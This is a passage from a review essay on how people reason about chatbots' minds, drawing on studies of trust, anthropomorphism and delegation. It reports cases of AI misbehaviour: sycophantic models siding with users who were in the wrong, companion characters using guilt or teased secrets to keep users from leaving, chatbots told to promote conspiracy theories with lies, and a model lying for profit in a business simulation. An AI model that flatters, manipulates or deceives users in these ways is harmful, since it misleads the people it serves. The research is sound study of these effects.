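Participants' predictions also depended on their own preferences. People who were more generous or more willing to gamble tended to expect the same of the chatbot. In the giving task, each additional token a participant gave away was associated with a prediction about 0.35 tokens higher. Across the nine tasks, the corresponding figure ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

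This is self-projection, and it would still be wrong with a different model. GPT-4o's average choice was the same whoever was predicting it, so the generous and the selfish participants could not both be right. A chatbot that remembers its user is a partial exception, because it might choose more generously for a generous person. Even then, the user would be wrong to expect it to share preferences it has had no chance to learn.

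To check whether participants were just repeating their earlier answers from memory, the researchers included a prediction about giving away part of 200 tokens, a choice participants had not made themselves. People who had been generous with 100 tokens again predicted more generosity, while their bets in the gambling tasks were much more weakly related to their predictions. This suggests they were projecting a general trait, though some may just have doubled a number they remembered.

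People project their preferences onto one another too. In September 2025 the researchers asked another 300 people to make the same choices and predict the average choices of other participants. Self-projection onto the chatbot was 87% as strong, on average, as self-projection onto people. But the predictions about people were much more accurate. For example, this second group gave away 20 tokens in the giving task and predicted that others would give 24. People who start from their own preferences will usually be roughly right about the average stranger but may be very wrong about a chatbot.

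These results fit the simulation account of folk psychology, according to which people predict what others will do by working out what they would do themselves. He et al. also mention a simpler possibility, that people fall back on whatever answer comes easily to mind because a chatbot's choices are hard to predict.

The researchers found no good evidence that experience with AI reduces projection. People who used AI tools at least two days a week projected slightly less, but the difference could be due to chance. Those with paid subscriptions projected about as much as everyone else, and people who had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT projected slightly more than those who had not. Frequent users did not make more accurate predictions either.

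The results do not rule out a moderate benefit from frequent use, a reduction in self-projection of as much as 0.16 from its typical strength of about 0.4. Ordinary use may also be poor training for this task. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes and help with e-mails seldom sees how it would divide her money, so she has little chance to learn that its choices would differ from hers.

### How a better-aligned chatbot can do more harm

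Mistaken predictions matter most when people let a chatbot decide for them. He and colleagues examine this with a mathematical model in which a person can make her usual choice, spend time studying the case, or delegate the decision to an AI system.

In an example with invented numbers, a man often receives requests from charities and has no time to look into them, so he gives each one €50. If he studied a charity, the amount he thought right would typically differ from €50 by about €10. He could instead let a chatbot decide, which would examine each charity thoroughly but always give €21 more than he would think right. Because he assumes that it chooses much as people do, he expects only half of this bias, or €10.50. That is slightly more than his usual error of about €10, so he doesn't use the chatbot.

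The company then improves the chatbot, which now gives only €19 too much. The man expects an error of €9.50 and hands over his donations.

| Version | Actual error if he delegates | Error he expects | What he does | His typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older chatbot | €21 | €10.50 | Gives €50 as usual | €10 |
| Better-aligned chatbot | €19 | €9.50 | Delegates | €19 |

The new version is closer to his preferences, but it nearly doubles his error because he starts delegating to it. He would have used neither version if he had understood the chatbot's bias. If he had already been delegating, the improvement would have helped him.

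The danger lasts until the chatbot's actual error falls below €10, when delegating becomes better than his usual method. Below that point he may still delegate when he would do better to study the charity himself. The stronger his own bias, the wider the range of chatbot errors that put him at risk. The highest score in the experiment, 0.20, corresponds to someone who anticipates only a fifth of the chatbot's bias and who would therefore accept any chatbot that gave less than €50 too much.

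Self-projection has a similar effect on people with unusual preferences. Suppose a chatbot gives what the average person would want to give. One woman would like to give €15 more than that, and another €20 more. If they both assume that the chatbot shares 40% of their difference from the average, they expect it to fall short by €9 and €12. The first woman delegates and ends up €15 short. The second keeps to her own usual amount and is typically only €10 off. She does better because her preferences are far enough from the chatbot's for her to notice the mismatch.

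Nobody in the experiment delegated anything, so these losses follow from the theory and were not observed. The theory also leaves out learning from results. The man might notice from his bank statement that he was giving more than he used to, but he could reasonably conclude that the chatbot had found better charities.

### Agreement that looks like goodwill

People judge an adviser's motives partly by how he treats them. If a friend who could easily disagree takes someone's side in a quarrel, this suggests that he thinks she was right and wishes her well. Chatbots take users' side very often. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did.

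The researchers took some of their material from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They selected 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, which had instructions to treat their actions as justified in one version and unjustified in the other. After eight rounds, people who had talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who had talked to the other version, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot's abilities 8% more and its integrity 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

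Of the study's measures, the integrity score comes closest to measuring perceived goodwill. It combines six ratings, including whether the chatbot "is genuine" and "has goodwill", according to an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The combined score rose, but this does not show how much the goodwill rating contributed.

Participants also failed to notice that the chatbot was biased in their favour. In their own words, they described the agreeable version as "objective", "fair" or "honest" about as often as the disapproving one. Stanford University (2026) suggests that this is partly because of the models' wording, which rarely told users outright that they were right. One user asked if it was wrong to have pretended to a girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The reply began, "Your actions, while unconventional", and continued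 in the same detached, academic tone.

An important limitation of the comparison is that the second chatbot was not neutral, because it was instructed to disapprove. The results therefore show that people trust a chatbot that takes their side more than one that criticises them, but not how much of the difference comes from liking flattery and how much from disliking criticism. People who called the disapproving chatbot objective were also mistaken, since it too had taken a position before hearing their story. Participants therefore failed to recognise a fixed position in either direction.

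Warmth mattered less than agreement. In another experiment, 804 people read replies to an imagined conflict, some in a friendly, personal style and others in a neutral one. The style made no detectable difference to how much the replies changed their judgments. Cheng and colleagues also showed 801 people the same replies, telling some that a person had written them and others that an AI system had. People trusted the supposed human more, but agreement from either source influenced them equally. Those who considered the adviser more objective were influenced more strongly.

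### How training on approval produces agreement

Training can make a chatbot agree with users without anyone intending it. If people tend to give better ratings to replies that agree with them, a reward model trained on those ratings will give such replies higher scores.

A man might ask a chatbot whether he was right to miss his sister's wedding, and it could reply that he was or that he should apologise. If 60 out of 100 raters in his position prefer the first reply, the reward model learns to score agreement slightly higher. Training then favours the higher-scoring reply each time, so the chatbot may end up agreeing in nearly every such case, even though 40% of the raters didn't prefer that reply.

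Cheng and colleagues provide evidence for the first step, as their participants rated the quality of agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher. They argue that training on immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic, but they did not train a model to test this. They point out that companies have little commercial reason to correct behavior that brings users back, though developers can still train against it. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may agree more or less often.

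A user who takes a chatbot's agreement as a sign of goodwill will expect it to warn her when she is about to make a mistake, as a good friend would. Someone who knows how training can reward agreement would instead predict that the chatbot will often side with whoever is telling the story. If the user has told the chatbot about a quarrel with her sister, she can test this by describing the quarrel in a new conversation from her sister's point of view. If the chatbot now supports the sister, its earlier support for the user was not a considered judgment.

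### Saying goodbye to a companion

The characters on companion apps often express wishes of their own. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how such characters reply when a user says goodbye, collecting 200 replies from each of six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user and chatted briefly with a character before saying goodbye.

In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were attempts to keep the user from leaving. Some complained that the user was leaving too soon, some hinted at a secret or a photograph, and others implied that the character would suffer. A few described the character physically stopping the user, as in role-play. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellbeing app called Flourish, produced no such replies.

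These figures show what the characters wrote, but not why. An operator might have instructed them to prolong conversations, or training might have rewarded replies that did so. A model could also produce a clinging farewell because such farewells are common in romantic fiction. Most of the companies earn money from subscriptions, advertising or extra features, which gives them a reason to encourage longer use, or at least not to discourage it. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressing them to stay, but one app is not enough to establish that its purpose explains the difference.

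De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 people each talk for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and say goodbye. When Jessie replied with an ordinary farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 more messages. When she instead said she wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When she pleaded that she existed only for them and needed them, they stayed for 42 seconds.

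Part of this effect is to be expected, because an ordinary farewell ends a conversation and the other messages invite a reply. Participants also reported how they felt. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the promise to say one more thing, and anger helped to explain why people answered the other messages. Guilt and enjoyment did not explain the effect of any of the messages. Guilt should have played a part if people had believed that Jessie would really suffer, although it might take longer than 15 minutes to become attached to her.

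The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote back. About 43% of these people answered politely, and some tried to comfort Jessie, including one who told her she had been "more than enough". They may have believed she had feelings, or they may just have been showing ordinary good manners, like some students who were polite to a desktop computer in the 1990s. Three-quarters of the people who wrote back repeated that they were leaving, so the messages mostly delayed them without changing their minds.

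In a further experiment, the tactics also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app. These participants seem to have been much more alert to pressure than Cheng and colleagues' participants were to flattery. One likely reason is that pressure interferes with what the user is trying to do, whereas agreement does not. The man has more reason to wonder why his companion Mia pleads with him at midnight than why she tells him he was right to quarrel with his boss.

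### Goals that somebody else has set

An operator can also give a chatbot a goal that has nothing to do with its apparent personality. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to talk with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers had instructed it to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The chatbot changed beliefs substantially in both directions.

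Participants rated the chatbot that promoted the conspiracy theory as more informative and more collaborative than the one that argued against it, and they trusted AI more afterward. Anyone who judged the chatbots' intentions by how helpful they seemed would therefore have been more suspicious of the one arguing against the theory. A chatbot's instructions were a much better guide to its intentions. When the researchers told it to provide only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting conspiracies. The model also mattered, since GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

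*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar comparison for political questions. Models that answered in their normal, informative way had no detectable effect on people's positions, but they became persuasive when the researchers instructed them to argue for one side. A user who knows how a chatbot usually answers may therefore not know how it will behave when an operator tells it to promote a cause.

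However, hidden goals do not always have much effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

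Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single conversation in which the chatbot was open about its purpose moved them roughly ten times as far, by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

The effect could be small even if users didn't see through the chatbot. An economic policy may rarely come up when people ask for recipes or help with spreadsheets, and a chatbot can't argue much for it in a few passing remarks. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) presents evidence that the amount of information matters a great deal. AI systems beat championship debaters and professional canvassers at changing people's minds, largely because they could supply more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match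 an AI limited to human writing speed and message length.

This kind of persuasion can work even when users judge the chatbot's motives correctly. But a user who expects the covert chatbot to give a balanced answer about the economic policy is still wrong, even if the answer hardly changes her opinion.

### Spite and ambition

Users can also make the opposite error and see human malice where there is none. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, one of Jessie's farewell messages described her grabbing the user's arm and refusing to let go. About a third of the people who replied to it reacted negatively, and one participant asked, "Are you threatening me?" The user in Erdal's thesis whose chatbot confessed to making fake websites also seems to have suspected a nasty trick.

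These remarks are weak evidence that people believe chatbots are hostile. The participant may have been playing along with the scene, and someone who calls a message creepy may be thinking of the people who designed it. Neither study measured how often users attribute spite or ambition to a chatbot, so the remarks show at most that some users do this.

Human projection explains participants' predictions about GPT-4o better than a suspicion that chatbots are selfish. Participants expected it to give away much less in the giving tasks than it did, but they also expected it to be slightly more generous than people and to cooperate far more often than it did. The tokens also belonged to the user, so a small gift would have been loyal to the user rather than greedy.

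When people do attribute spite to a chatbot, they are likely to predict its behaviour badly. Suppose a chatbot gives a woman a curt answer after she insults it, and she decides that it is punishing her. A spiteful person would hold a grudge, so she might apologise or expect bad service for the rest of the week. But the chatbot may have been continuing the conversation's hostile tone. If so, she can get a better answer by starting a new conversation, unless the product carries the old one over.

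Ambition is a harder case because a chatbot can pursue a goal persistently and dishonestly, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it had to maximise a business's profit in the simulation. An owner who considers it ambitious would be right to check its work, but he might also expect it to chase profit in any job he gave it, as an ambitious employee would. The simulation provides no evidence that it would do so. Before replacing the chatbot, he could change its instructions and see whether the lying stops.

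## How attributed minds affect trust

A user's stated trust in a chatbot can differ from her reliance on it, which means acting on its output. The woman in the museum exchange might tell a friend that she doesn't trust chatbots, then plan her weekend around opening times that a chatbot gave her. Or she might say she trusts it completely and still check the museum's website before leaving home. Her reliance is warranted if she has good reason to expect the output to be at least as good as whatever she would otherwise use.

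*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) defines overreliance as accepting a wrong answer and underreliance as rejecting a right one. These definitions are easier to measure, but they apply to each answer separately, so they can make sensible people look careless. Someone who always follows a source that is right 95% of the time will accept some wrong answers, but would often do worse by second-guessing it.

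*Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) argues that people trust chatbots partly because of their conversational form, and that this trust is often higher and less accurate than trust in industrial machines. If so, people who attribute more of a mind to a chatbot might rely on it more, and making it seem more human might increase trust.

### Advice about forty pairs of countries

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, tested whether attributing a mind to ChatGPT was linked to relying on its advice in 410 American adults. Each participant answered 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. After each answer, participants saw "ChatGPT's choice" and could switch. The advice actually came from people who had answered the same questions in an earlier study.

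Participants also rated ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness and 20 other mental states on a scale from 1 to 100, either before or after this task. Ten of these states were related to intelligence, such as memory and reasoning, and ten to experience, such as fear and pleasure. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

When the advice contradicted their answer, participants switched 58% of the time. People who rated ChatGPT's intelligence higher switched more often, by about 3 percentage points for every 10 points on the scale (a regression coefficient of 0.31). People who rated its experience higher switched less often, with a coefficient of −1.04. That figure probably overstates the link for a typical participant, because the regression model lets the effect of one rating depend on the other. Colombatto and colleagues describe the relationship as weak.

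Consciousness ratings had a slight negative correlation with switching (−0.10), and the researchers found strong evidence against a positive one. But people who rated consciousness higher reported more trust in ChatGPT's advice, both on the task (a correlation of 0.11) and generally (0.25). Stated trust predicted switching fairly well, with correlations of 0.58 for trust on the task and 0.41 for general trust. Still, a researcher who had asked only about trust might have concluded that seeing consciousness in ChatGPT makes people follow its advice.

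These results cannot show that attributing a mind causes over-reliance. One reason is that the advice was about as accurate as participants' own first answers (62.5% correct versus 62.7%). Each question had two options, so whenever the advice differed from a participant's first answer, exactly one of them was right, and the advice was right in almost exactly half of those cases. Following the advice more often therefore made almost no difference to participants' accuracy on average. It was also reasonable, because the researchers had told them that the advice came from ChatGPT, which they could expect to be more accurate about populations than they were.

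The other reason is that the researchers compared people who already held different beliefs about ChatGPT, rather than changing anyone's beliefs, and those people may have differed in other ways too. For example, frequent users of companion apps such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and also followed less of its advice. Another problem is that the intelligence scale includes "knowing" and "memory", and people who think ChatGPT knows a lot would be expected to accept its answers to factual questions. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes an attempt to change people's beliefs with short videos.

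### Making a chatbot seem more human

In most experiments on this question, researchers change the chatbot's behaviour or appearance and then ask participants how much they trust it. In one of the largest, people came to see a chatbot as more human without trusting it more. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues had 2,400 people in six countries chat with GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food. The most human-like version had a person's name, wrote informally at a varying speed, showed empathy and asked friendly questions. The least human-like version had a robot emoji and kept mainly to facts.

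People rated one version of the chatbot 0.39 points more human-like than the other on a five-point scale, but no more intelligent or competent. They then decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot in a game with a real reward at stake. The amounts the two groups entrusted differed by 0.002 standard deviations, and the researchers could rule out a difference as large as 0.2, which is conventionally a small effect. However, people sent more messages to the more human-like version.

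These averages may hide differences between countries. Brazilian participants tended to report more trust in a human-like chatbot, while Japanese participants reported less trust in a version that looked human but behaved impersonally. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues treat these differences as exploratory.

Describing a product in human terms had a similarly small effect on stated trust. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, showed 954 people pairs of invented products, such as two AI tutors. One description in each pair used human-like language, such as saying that the product knows or decides things, and the other used plainer technical language. People said they would trust the product with the human-like description more, as users, in 2,544 of 4,985 cases (51%), which is consistent with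 no preference.

There were exceptions for some products, but only the preference for human-like descriptions of personal assistants appeared in both rounds of the survey. Removing human-like language can also mislead people. A few participants did not realise that the plainly described products used AI, and one thought a legal program would be more accurate because it "doesn't use neural networks".

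Neither experiment made the product seem more capable. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied competence separately from warmth. They instructed Gemini 2.0 to show a minimal, medium or maximal amount of each, and 58 people talked to all nine combinations. Another 57 people talked to versions that varied in cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). The table shows how much participants' average ratings, on seven-point scales, rose between the minimal and maximal versions.

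| What the researchers increased | Rise in human-likeness | Rise in stated trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.31 | 0.60 |
| Competence | No detectable effect | 2.31 |
| Affective empathy | 0.49 | No detectable effect |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.37 | 0.50 |

In one study, competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did, without making the chatbot seem more human. Affective empathy showed the opposite pattern. This agrees with Colombatto and colleagues' finding that people follow a system's advice more when they consider it intelligent than when they think it can feel. However, the least competent version was instructed to be less capable and coherent, so distrusting it was sensible. The participants were young (21 on average), and the study measured only self-reported trust.

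### A correlation that an experiment did not confirm

Macrine's evidence about voice and the word "I" comes from *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024), an experiment with much smaller changes. Participants asked a simulated LLM 20 set questions, and it answered in text, with or without a voice. Its replies began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

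The voice had only a small effect on how accurate the answers seemed, multiplying the odds of a higher rating by at most about 1.2 (coefficient 0.10). It had no detectable effect on how trustworthy people found the system overall, how risky they thought it would be to rely on a wrong answer, or whether they said they would check. The word "I" had no general effect on any of these ratings. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) also found, among 1,530 people, that voice affected how accurate the answers seemed but "I" had no general effect.

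In the 2024 experiment, people who rated the system as more human-like also rated it as much more trustworthy, even though neither the voice nor the word "I" had changed its trustworthiness rating. The questionnaire may explain part of this correlation. One of the five items in its "anthropomorphism" scale was a rating of the system's competence, so people who thought the system competent gave it a higher anthropomorphism score by definition.

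In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by measuring intelligence and human-likeness separately. They also divided trust into judgments of an assistant's ability, its integrity (whether it is honest and principled) and its benevolence (whether it has the user's interests in mind). In the study, 270 Reddit users saw an AI assistant that summarised a post, and in some versions also labelled its topic and checked its facts.

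People who considered the assistant intelligent rated its ability, benevolence and integrity higher, especially its ability (standardised coefficient 0.65). With perceived intelligence held constant, people who found it more human-like rated its benevolence higher (0.34), but not its ability (0.02) or integrity (0.07). These are correlations between answers to the same survey, so they do not establish causation. But they suggest why human-likeness makes so little difference in a quiz. Someone who wants to know the population of Colombia needs an accurate source, and may not care whether it is benevolent.

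### Warmth and wrong answers

Yazan and colleagues measured reliance by giving 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions, such as the year in which a country first recognised internet access as a human right. A chatbot suggested the right answer to three of them and a wrong answer to the other three. For some participants the chatbot was neutral, and for others it used emojis and began with "Amazing question!". Everyone could search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

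Yazan and colleagues conclude that a chatbot's warmth increases overreliance. When the chatbot was warm, the odds that people agreed with its wrong answers roughly doubled (coefficient 0.72). For example, someone who would accept a neutral chatbot's wrong answer 40% of the time would accept a warm one's about 58% of the time.

However, the coefficient for right answers was nearly as large, at 0.66, and just short of statistical significance. Warmth may therefore have made people slightly more likely to agree with any answer. Even this is uncertain, because the effect was not significant when all the answers were analysed together. Warmth also had no detectable effect on how often people checked or how many questions they got right. People could agree with more wrong answers without scoring lower, because each question had four options and those who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could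 still choose another wrong one.

Beliefs about what the chatbot could do mattered much more than its manner. People were far less likely to agree with it if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, which led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones. Those who said they generally trusted chatbots agreed with it more often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to open other websites. Their trust did not help them tell when to rely on it. Checking seemed to be largely a habit, since 82 of the 199 participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none.

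The claim that anthropomorphism raises trust is too broad. People who think a chatbot is intelligent tend to say they trust it and to follow its advice. People who think it is conscious also tend to say they trust it, but in the one experiment that compared the two beliefs, they were no more likely to follow its advice. A chatbot's friendly behaviour can raise stated trust somewhat, but its effect on what people do is small or uncertain.

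### Advice about feelings and health

All of this evidence about reliance comes from factual questions, where a capacity for feeling has little obvious use. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that this capacity may matter more when people want advice about relationships or mental health. For example, a man who has just lost his father might ignore a chatbot's advice about grief if he thinks it has never felt grief.

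Kadambi and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot about relationships, healthy living, biology or American history, which allows a limited test of whether empathy matters much more in personal conversations. People found the chatbot more human-like when they discussed the two personal topics, but they did not trust it more. Among those who talked to the warm and competent versions, the average human-likeness rating was 4.1 for personal topics and 3.3 for factual ones. Accounting for the topic also explained little more of the variation in people's ratings, which is weak evidence that empathy does not matter much more in personal conversations. However, each half of the study had only about 14 people per topic.

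A chatbot's claims of closeness can even reduce trust. *CompanionSim* (2026), which used synthetic conversations, found that Americans liked a chatbot less when it claimed to have a relationship with the user. They also rated it less human-like and trusted it less, both emotionally and as a competent source. But people rating a stranger's conversation may be put off by a claim that would please a long-term user of the same companion.

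People's stated trust in personal advice may also be a poor guide to how it affects them. Cheng and colleagues' participants, for example, trusted advice more when they thought a person had written it, but that belief did not make the advice more influential.

Evidence about medical advice is also mostly self-reported. In the 2024 experiment by Cohn and colleagues, saying "I" made answers about medicines seem slightly more accurate and less risky, but it had the opposite effect on answers about careers. Participants were more inclined to say they would check answers about health and medicines than answers about travel. In the 2026 study, people aged 58 to 78 were especially likely to say they would check medical information. Neither experiment recorded whether anyone actually checked. The phrase "Here's what I found" also gives people little reason to think that a chatbot cares about them.

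A better test would have a chatbot give people both sound and unsound advice about a real health problem, with some people believing that the chatbot could feel concern for them and others believing that it could not. If believing in its concern made them follow the unsound advice more often, then attributing feelings to the chatbot would be causing over-reliance.

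## Whether folk psychology is the cause

Users who treated a chatbot as a person would make many of the errors that researchers have found, but users could also make those errors for other reasons. The woman in the museum exchange may have accepted "Monday" because she expected the chatbot to know the answer, as a helpful friend would. She may instead have thought that it had looked up the museum's hours, or she may have believed the company's advertising.

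*Technological folie à deux* sets out part of the case that folk psychology causes users' misconceptions about chatbots. Listeners sensibly give more weight to a confident speaker, but this habit is likely to mislead them with a chatbot, which can sound confident even when it is wrong. However, someone might also believe a chatbot's confident answer because they think computers don't make mistakes. Researchers can separate such explanations only by finding cases where they predict different errors, or by changing one supposed cause and seeing whether the errors change too.

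### Beliefs about computers

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what an AI system does when it answers a question. Mishra (2026) analysed their data in *How do people think AI works*. The most common answer, from 45%, was that it looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 28% said, correctly, that it guesses which words should come next, 21% said it follows a script of prewritten replies, and 6% said a human in the background writes each answer. Regular users did no better, with 44% choosing the database and 27% the right answer.

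Mishra thinks the database belief probably leads people to trust chatbots too much, which is plausible, but his analysis doesn't test it. The survey also can't show that people think of chatbots as databases rather than as minds, because none of its four answer choices mentioned thinking. Someone who imagines a chatbot pondering her question would have had to choose one of the four anyway. She could also believe that a chatbot both looks things up and has a mind, as a librarian does.

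A user who thinks the chatbot looks up its answers in a database should expect the same answer every time she asks a question. She should also expect it to find nothing when it has no record, so an invented court case or a dead link would surprise her. A user who applies folk psychology to the chatbot can anticipate such errors, because a friend might misremember or bluff. In the museum exchange, either belief would lead the woman to accept "Monday". If she assumes that her correction went into the database, either would also lead her to expect "Tuesday" next week.

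Such beliefs fall under what psychologists call the machine heuristic. *Machine heuristic* (2024) describes it as a mental shortcut that people apply to automated systems, based on the assumption that machines perform better than humans. Molina and Sundar (2022), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI*, distinguish a positive version, the belief that machines are more accurate and precise than people, from a negative one, the belief that machines cannot make nuanced, subjective judgments. Someone who holds both beliefs might trust a chatbot's answer about train times but not its advice about her marriage.

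*When the source is a bot* describes a dozen people who trusted Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, for reasons like these. "This technology knows everything," one said. "What do I know compared to it?" The researchers did not see this attitude when participants used Google, where they scrolled through the results and chose among them. Trust in computers alone should have produced the same attitude with both tools, so something about receiving a finished answer from the chatbot must also have mattered.

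Beliefs about computers explain some earlier results better than folk psychology does. For example, people expected an AI to speed up far more tasks than a highly intelligent person would. But such beliefs do not explain Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics results. *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems* describes a "perfect automation schema", the common assumption that machines are perfect, which people hold until they see them fail. Someone who applied this assumption to ChatGPT would have expected it to do equally well on every question, but participants expected it to do much worse on the questions that people find hard.

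### Does calling it an AI make it seem neutral?

If people trust chatbots because they think computers are neutral, they should trust a message more when they believe a computer wrote it. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) tested this with conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Participants debated a theory with a chatbot that argued against it. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to a person, such as a journalist in training. The chatbot's instructions were the same in both cases.

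Ballot and colleagues found the opposite of what they had predicted. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 percentage points among people who thought they were debating an AI, and by about 13 points among those who thought they were debating a human. People also rated the supposed human as more neutral.

Within the AI group, participants who thought more highly of machines did see the chatbot as more neutral (a correlation of 0.51) and changed their minds more (0.33). But the researchers measured these opinions after the debate, so being persuaded may have improved people's view of machines. The amount of agency people saw in the chatbot was almost uncorrelated with how far they changed their minds (0.02), which doesn't support folk psychology as the cause either.

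The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, which weakens the comparison because those who remained in that group may have been more trusting in general. But the excluded participants had similar starting beliefs, ages and education, and the result held after the researchers adjusted for a difference in gender. An earlier study by Boissin and colleagues, using a similar method and a wider range of conspiracy theories, found no difference between the two labels.

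*Normalizing AI* (Jung, Piercy and Spence, 2026) also found that labelling a source as human or AI had little effect. The study showed 233 people a short tweet from either a human journalist or an AI news bot. People who endorsed the machine heuristic rated the source as more credible and objective, but across the whole sample, ratings did not differ between the journalist and the bot. The questionnaire used to measure the machine heuristic may therefore partly measure a general readiness to believe what one reads.

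Some people believe that computers are neutral, which could help explain why Cheng and colleagues' participants described a flattering chatbot as "objective". But in the same research, agreement influenced people equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a person, so flattery can work without a belief that computers are neutral.

### Using what one knows about people

Perhaps users rely on folk psychology only because they have no better way to understand chatbots. In-Mind calls treating AI like a person "a coping strategy" for dealing with systems that even their engineers cannot fully explain, and adds that it may often work surprisingly well. On this view, users' errors resemble the way people reason about other people, but ignorance causes them, and users would stop reasoning this way if they had better information.

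This explanation and an ingrained habit lead to the same first guess, so they differ mainly in what happens next. Suppose a woman knows that people give away about 30 tokens out of 100 in a giving task, while a particular chatbot gives 50. She has never seen it do this, so she predicts 30. If she treats her knowledge of people as worth ten observations of the chatbot, her prediction after seeing n of its choices should be:

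prediction = (10 × 30 + n × 50) / (10 + n)

After ten choices she predicts 40, and after forty choices she predicts 46. If an ingrained habit were responsible, her prediction would stay closer to 30, or return to it as soon as she faced a slightly different task.

Some evidence suggests that people do use information when they get it. In a study that In-Mind describes, participants estimated numbers with advice from ChatGPT. They gave the advice more weight when it came with an explanation, but less when the explanation suggested that the advice was poor. In the study by He and colleagues, however, frequent AI users were no better at predicting a chatbot's choices, though they had probably seen few choices of this kind.

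People may also know less about human decisions than they think. In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Andrea Bonezzi, Massimiliano Ostinelli and Johann Melzner argued that people feel they understand a human's decision better than an algorithm's, even though they cannot see how either one decided. They proposed that people project their own way of deciding onto other humans more than onto algorithms, and mistake this projection for understanding.

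If a chatbot seems human enough to invite the same projection, a user could predict its behavior wrongly and still feel that they understand it. The woman might find the story about the other museum satisfying because she can imagine making that mistake herself. But she could be just as wrong about why a friend named the wrong day. An error about a chatbot supports the claim about folk psychology only if the same way of thinking works better for people. He and colleagues' self-projection results meet this condition, since projection worked much better when people were predicting one another.

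### Marketing and design

Companies also tell users what to expect. *Beyond humanism* quotes the websites of several companion apps. Kindroid offers a friend with "lifelike memory", and Nomi a being whose memory "rivals our own". A user who expects such a companion to remember her birthday may have got that expectation from the website rather than from folk psychology.

If advertising is the cause, users' errors should match what the advertising claims. Users of two apps built on the same model should expect different things if the companies describe the apps differently. Some might expect a better memory than any friend has, which folk psychology would not predict. Both explanations predict that users of an app advertised as an "empathetic friend" will expect it to care about them. But advertising can't be necessary, because users confided in ELIZA even though Weizenbaum did not market it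 as a friend.

Product design is harder to separate from folk psychology. *Chatbots Are Not People*, a report by the American campaign group Public Citizen, blames companies for design choices that make chatbots appear to have uniquely human qualities. *Why we believe chatbots* similarly argues that users trust fluency, confidence and responsiveness instead of accuracy, but it says this happens because these features trigger people's social habits. If so, design would be an earlier step in the same process, since a chatbot's friendly "I" can mislead users only if they react to it as they would to a person.

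Design would be a rival explanation to folk psychology if it caused errors without any social reaction from users. For example, a search page that displayed one answer in large type might discourage people from checking it, even without a name, voice or conversation. A fair comparison would show the same answer on such a page and in a chat.

| Explanation | What it predicts and folk psychology does not | Where the two coincide | What should reduce the errors |
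|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about computers | Users expect the same answer every time | Users accept a confident factual answer | Explaining how a chatbot produces text |
| A default under uncertainty | Errors shrink quickly once users see how the chatbot behaves | New users expect it to choose as people do | Feedback on what it actually does |
| Marketing and design | Expectations differ between products built on the same model | Users expect a companion to care about them | Different advertising or a different interface |

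### Machines, tools or companions

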